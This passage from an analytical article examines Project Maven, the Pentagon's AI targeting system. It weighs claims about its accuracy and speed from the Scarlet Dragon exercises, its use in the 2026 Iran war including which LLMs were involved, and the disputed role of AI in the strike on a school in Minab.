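Analysts in Somalia also initially gave up on the software, so the Americans there may not have used it much at first. Maven probably played no part in some of the 153 strikes, but the Pentagon has not disclosed which. Shabibi acknowledges this and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough sample.

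The study's more modest conclusion, that there was no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is better supported. Civilian deaths did not fall after the software arrived, and the share of strikes that hurt civilians rose. Looser rules could have pushed the toll higher without Maven, so it may still have prevented some deaths, but nobody has produced data to show that. Somalia was also an odd place to look for safety gains. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, described it to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, and Manson writes that the operational risks of mistakes there were lower.

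According to Bot Mutiny, Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The article included no response from the Pentagon, the only party that could say which of the 153 strikes involved the software, if it kept a record.

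## How much faster: from Scarlet Dragon to the Iran war

Officials have said much more about Maven's speed than its accuracy. Most of their early speed figures come from the XVIII Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps headquarters, according to *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, from the U.S. Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense).

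### How the exercises grew

The corps first used live weapons in the series in December 2020. Working with Marines, its soldiers used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open at Fort Bragg. The software passed the location to a Marine missile system, which hit the tank, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. It was the series' first AI-assisted artillery strike. The organisers had made the search easy, and because armies also use inflatable tanks as decoys, the same detection would have been a mistake in a war.

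Three more rounds followed in 2021. By the fourth, in October, Air Force and Marine jets, Navy aircraft and Army rocket launchers were taking part. The software searched satellite images of 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia for simulated targets. Aircraft were due to drop two bombs at the end of the exercise, but bad weather stopped them, C4ISRNET reported. The Space Force and NATO allies joined in 2023, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office began helping to pay for the exercises.

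Each round of the exercise moves from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets, Probasco writes, and the software changes on a 90-day cycle. Developers build a new version, soldiers try it in an exercise and report their complaints, and the developers fix the problems before the next exercise. Company engineers work beside the soldiers, and the programme has sometimes given two companies the same job to compare the results. At least 21 companies took part, and interviewees suggested as many as 70. The contractor MORSE Corporation tested the algorithms throughout, but Probasco does not give its results.

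In the December 2025 round, artillery crews practised loading a HIMARS rocket launcher onto a transport plane while receiving targeting data through MSS, so that they could land, fire and leave quickly. Radars and air-defence vehicles tracked Apache helicopters and drones, and a large drone released smaller ones from its wings. The corps planned to take the series to Japan in 2026. One of its warrant officers said that Scarlet Dragon has no "defined timelines or deliverables" and that people try whatever might work. This approach is good for inventing things but makes them hard to measure.

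### What the exercise figures count

Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, told a conference on 21 August 2024 that the first "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours, and that the corps could now do it in under a minute. MeriTalk (2024) and Army Times reported the speech. In October 2021, the corps's chief data officer had said that the time needed to move data "from sensor to shooter" had fallen by nearly 50 per cent. If both officials were describing the same process, it took about six hours in 2021, and the corps cut nearly all of that time over the next three years.

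It is unclear whether the timing starts when the satellite takes the picture, when the algorithm marks the tank, or when an officer presses send. A minute is enough to send a message to people who have already agreed on a target, but hardly enough for an analyst to check the picture, a lawyer to consider the surroundings and a commander to decide. The time probably fell because MSS removed a lot of waiting and retyping, not because people now make the same judgment 700 times faster.

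Bloomberg's February 2024 feature on Maven reported that one targeting officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour with the software, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. It is unclear how much of the saving came from typing and how much from thinking, and one officer's pace may not be typical.

Probasco is the source of the claim that, with MSS, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff behind it. The only evidence is Probasco's unattributed interviews and the one exercise the team watched. CSIS describes the claim as an "assessment" of the 2023–2024 exercise series, and Army Times says the 20 soldiers managed "the same workload", a stronger claim than matching the cell's performance.

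Probasco does not define performance, which could mean speed, volume or something else. The comparison also does not control for the difference between a war and an exercise. The Iraq cell faced an enemy that hid and moved in towns full of civilians, while the corps chose its own practice targets and could rehearse. Communications and satellites also improved a great deal in the 20 years between the two, independently of Maven. It is also unclear who counts as staff. If the 2,000 included people who collected intelligence, a fair count for the corps would include the satellite operators, the people who labelled the training images and the company engineers in the room. MSS may well have saved a lot of labour, but this comparison is not enough to establish a ratio of 100 to 1.

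The figure of 1,000 an hour began as a goal of Army leaders, who, Probasco writes, wanted firing units to make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour. A decision could be to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Army Times quoted the goal accurately, but wrote in its headline that small teams "may" probe 1,000 targets an hour. Without the "may", the goal for decisions can be mistaken for a rate of finding or even attacking targets. Probasco describes no exercise that reached 1,000 an hour, so it is a mistake to present the figure as something the corps has achieved.

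A single person making 1,000 decisions an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing the work evenly would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds each if two people had to review every one. Thirteen officers could reach 1,000 an hour at the pace of the officer in Bloomberg's report, who handled 80, so the goal is more realistic than it sounds. Whether it is safe depends largely on how many of the decisions are easy dismissals. If 900 were obvious false alarms that took 20 seconds each, the team of 20 could spend nine minutes on each of the other 100. If most of the thousand were plausible targets near houses, 72 seconds would be alarmingly short.

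### The pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, MSS helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the software. Harper reported that in September Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the same total after one month. Stanley's timing fits better with that of Manson, who recalled in an interview published on 9 April that the total was then about 12,000.

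The first day averaged about 42 targets an hour, and the 38 days averaged about 14. The pace dropped soon after the first day. In a sworn statement, Stanley counted over 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. If 1,000 of those came on the first day, the next three days also averaged about 14 an hour.

That pattern makes it hard to credit the software with the opening total. If MSS had determined the rate, the rate should have held steady or risen as staff gained experience. The first-day peak seems to reflect a list prepared before the war, with aircraft and missiles massed to hit it. Manson made a similar point to Hendrix, saying that the thousand targets didn't "have to be because of AI", though she had separate reporting that CENTCOM was using MSS. The software may have helped most with building the list, but officials have not disclosed how long that took or how long it would have taken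 without AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of CENTCOM, told Washington that by July the list "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources O'Connor cites from Axios.

Another claim is that Maven's capacity rose from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that LLMs had then made it another five times faster. GZERO Media (2026) gives Manson's figures as about 1,000 targets a day before LLMs and 5,000 with them. The starting figure of under 100 comes from dividing 1,000 by ten. CSIS's "tenfold" figure for the first day in Iran may come from the same official, in which case it is not independent evidence of the speedup.

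| Figure | What it counts | Average interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 an hour | One officer's sign-offs | 45 seconds | Bloomberg |
| 1,000 an hour | Goal for decisions, including dismissals | 3.6 seconds | Probasco |
| 5,000 a day | Claimed capacity with LLMs | 17 seconds | GZERO Media |
| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck in Iran | 86 seconds | CSIS |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in Iran | About 4 minutes | Harper |

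Even on its busiest reported day in Iran, the United States struck only about a fifth of the 5,000 targets that Maven could supposedly process. Either the capacity figure includes many candidates that people reject, or something else limited the strikes, perhaps the supply of aircraft, missiles and worthwhile targets.

### Claude or Grok

Manson's reporting and CSIS both name Claude as the LLM in MSS during the war. In June, Stanley stated under oath that Project Maven was already using Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The statement supported a government brief in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, so the government had a reason to stress Grok's military value. Space War published the AFP news agency's account as *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

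In the sentence AFP quotes, Stanley credits MSS, not Grok, with the 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Later coverage blurred the two. L'Orient Today wrote of "Grok's Maven Smart Systems", and Truthdig's opinion piece *Release the Minab Report* says Grok itself enabled the strikes. Truthdig also dates xAI's Pentagon deal to 23 February, five days before the war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work, so it is doubtful that Grok was doing much on the first day. Claude was probably in use then, with Grok added at some point before mid-June.

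Each model's role is less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". That is suspiciously close to the number of targets struck, and if it is right, commanders hit nearly everything Claude proposed. Someone may have taken the strike count and credited Claude with the targets because it was in the software.

### The school at Minab

About an hour into the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The provincial governor put the time at around 10:45 a.m. (cited in Amnesty International, 2026). *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile.

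Counts of the dead vary. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave Iranian state media's figure of at least 175. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, gave at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Later counts are lower. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, and Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) gives more than 150, also including 120 children. Iran had shut down the internet, so Amnesty's investigators could not speak directly to witnesses or families.

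The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its compound. Amnesty's satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was on an American target list, according to the Post's report.

Truthdig argues that because the missile spared a clinic opened in the same complex about a year earlier, the Americans must have been either careless about the school or aiming at it. An old target list would also explain why the missile hit the school and not the clinic. It could include the school building, which had once belonged to the base, and leave out the clinic, which didn't yet exist when the list was made.

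A preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault for the Iran school strike, an unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026), and a formal investigation began in March. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of its intelligence. The Pentagon had still not released the investigation's findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

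Leaks fill some of the gap. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and left a note, which later staff missed partly because the military's systems were not connected. O'Connor writes that officials quoted in various media reports have also blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who put the fault on people. It notes that public satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers working from old information would have had little reason to look for these changes unless they compared new images with old ones.

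More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had used AI, including MSS, to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. CENTCOM declined to tell the Post whether AI had a role, citing the investigation, and no public evidence establishes that it did. The military was using MSS across the campaign, so it may have used the system to process the target up to the order to fire, but that would not mean an algorithm chose the building. If the school was already on an old list, finding it did not require computer vision. An LLM might have moved it up the list or repeated its old label, but only the military's files could show whether that happened. CENTCOM could not say whether AI played a part in an earlier strike, which killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in 2024.

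### Whether speed leaves time to check

The military answers worries about speed by saying that commanders always make the final call. Cogbill said in 2024 that a human was there to "override if the AI starts to stray". Cooper said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". There is a good argument behind this. Cukor estimated that before MSS, staff spent nearly all their time gathering data. Software that gathers it for them could free hours for checking, which would make the process both faster and more careful.

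The effect of faster targeting depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that they mainly use the systems to generate as many targets as possible, leaving operators an "exceedingly small" window to review each one. Manson told GZERO Media that an artillery targeter, apparently the officer whose rapid approvals Kraus reported, began as a sceptic but came to accept detections with little idea why the software had flagged them. The officer could overrule the software at any moment, as the military says, but would need a reason to doubt it, which a label on a screen seldom provides.

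Minab is weaker evidence for the critics' account than it first appears. The school had been separate from the base for about a decade, and the missile hit it in the first hour of a war whose start the Americans and Israelis chose. If the target came from a prepared list, there was time to check it. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare recent satellite pictures of a site with old ones. A thousand sites would take 500 hours, or about three working days for a team of 20. That is manageable before a planned war, but impossible on the day itself. Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked for such a review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also drastically cut back the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, Michigan Public reported, so fewer people were responsible for requesting one.

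*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab in a series of American errors that includes a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people. That strike happened before Project Maven existed, which weakens the claim that AI is the root of the problem but does not justify faster targeting. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies the existing process can produce the same errors faster.

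Lewis worries less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards, because without that check the military can't tell if its tools are helping. Militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, Lewis said, "so they don't get them". An obvious feature would be a warning that nobody had reviewed a site for ten years.
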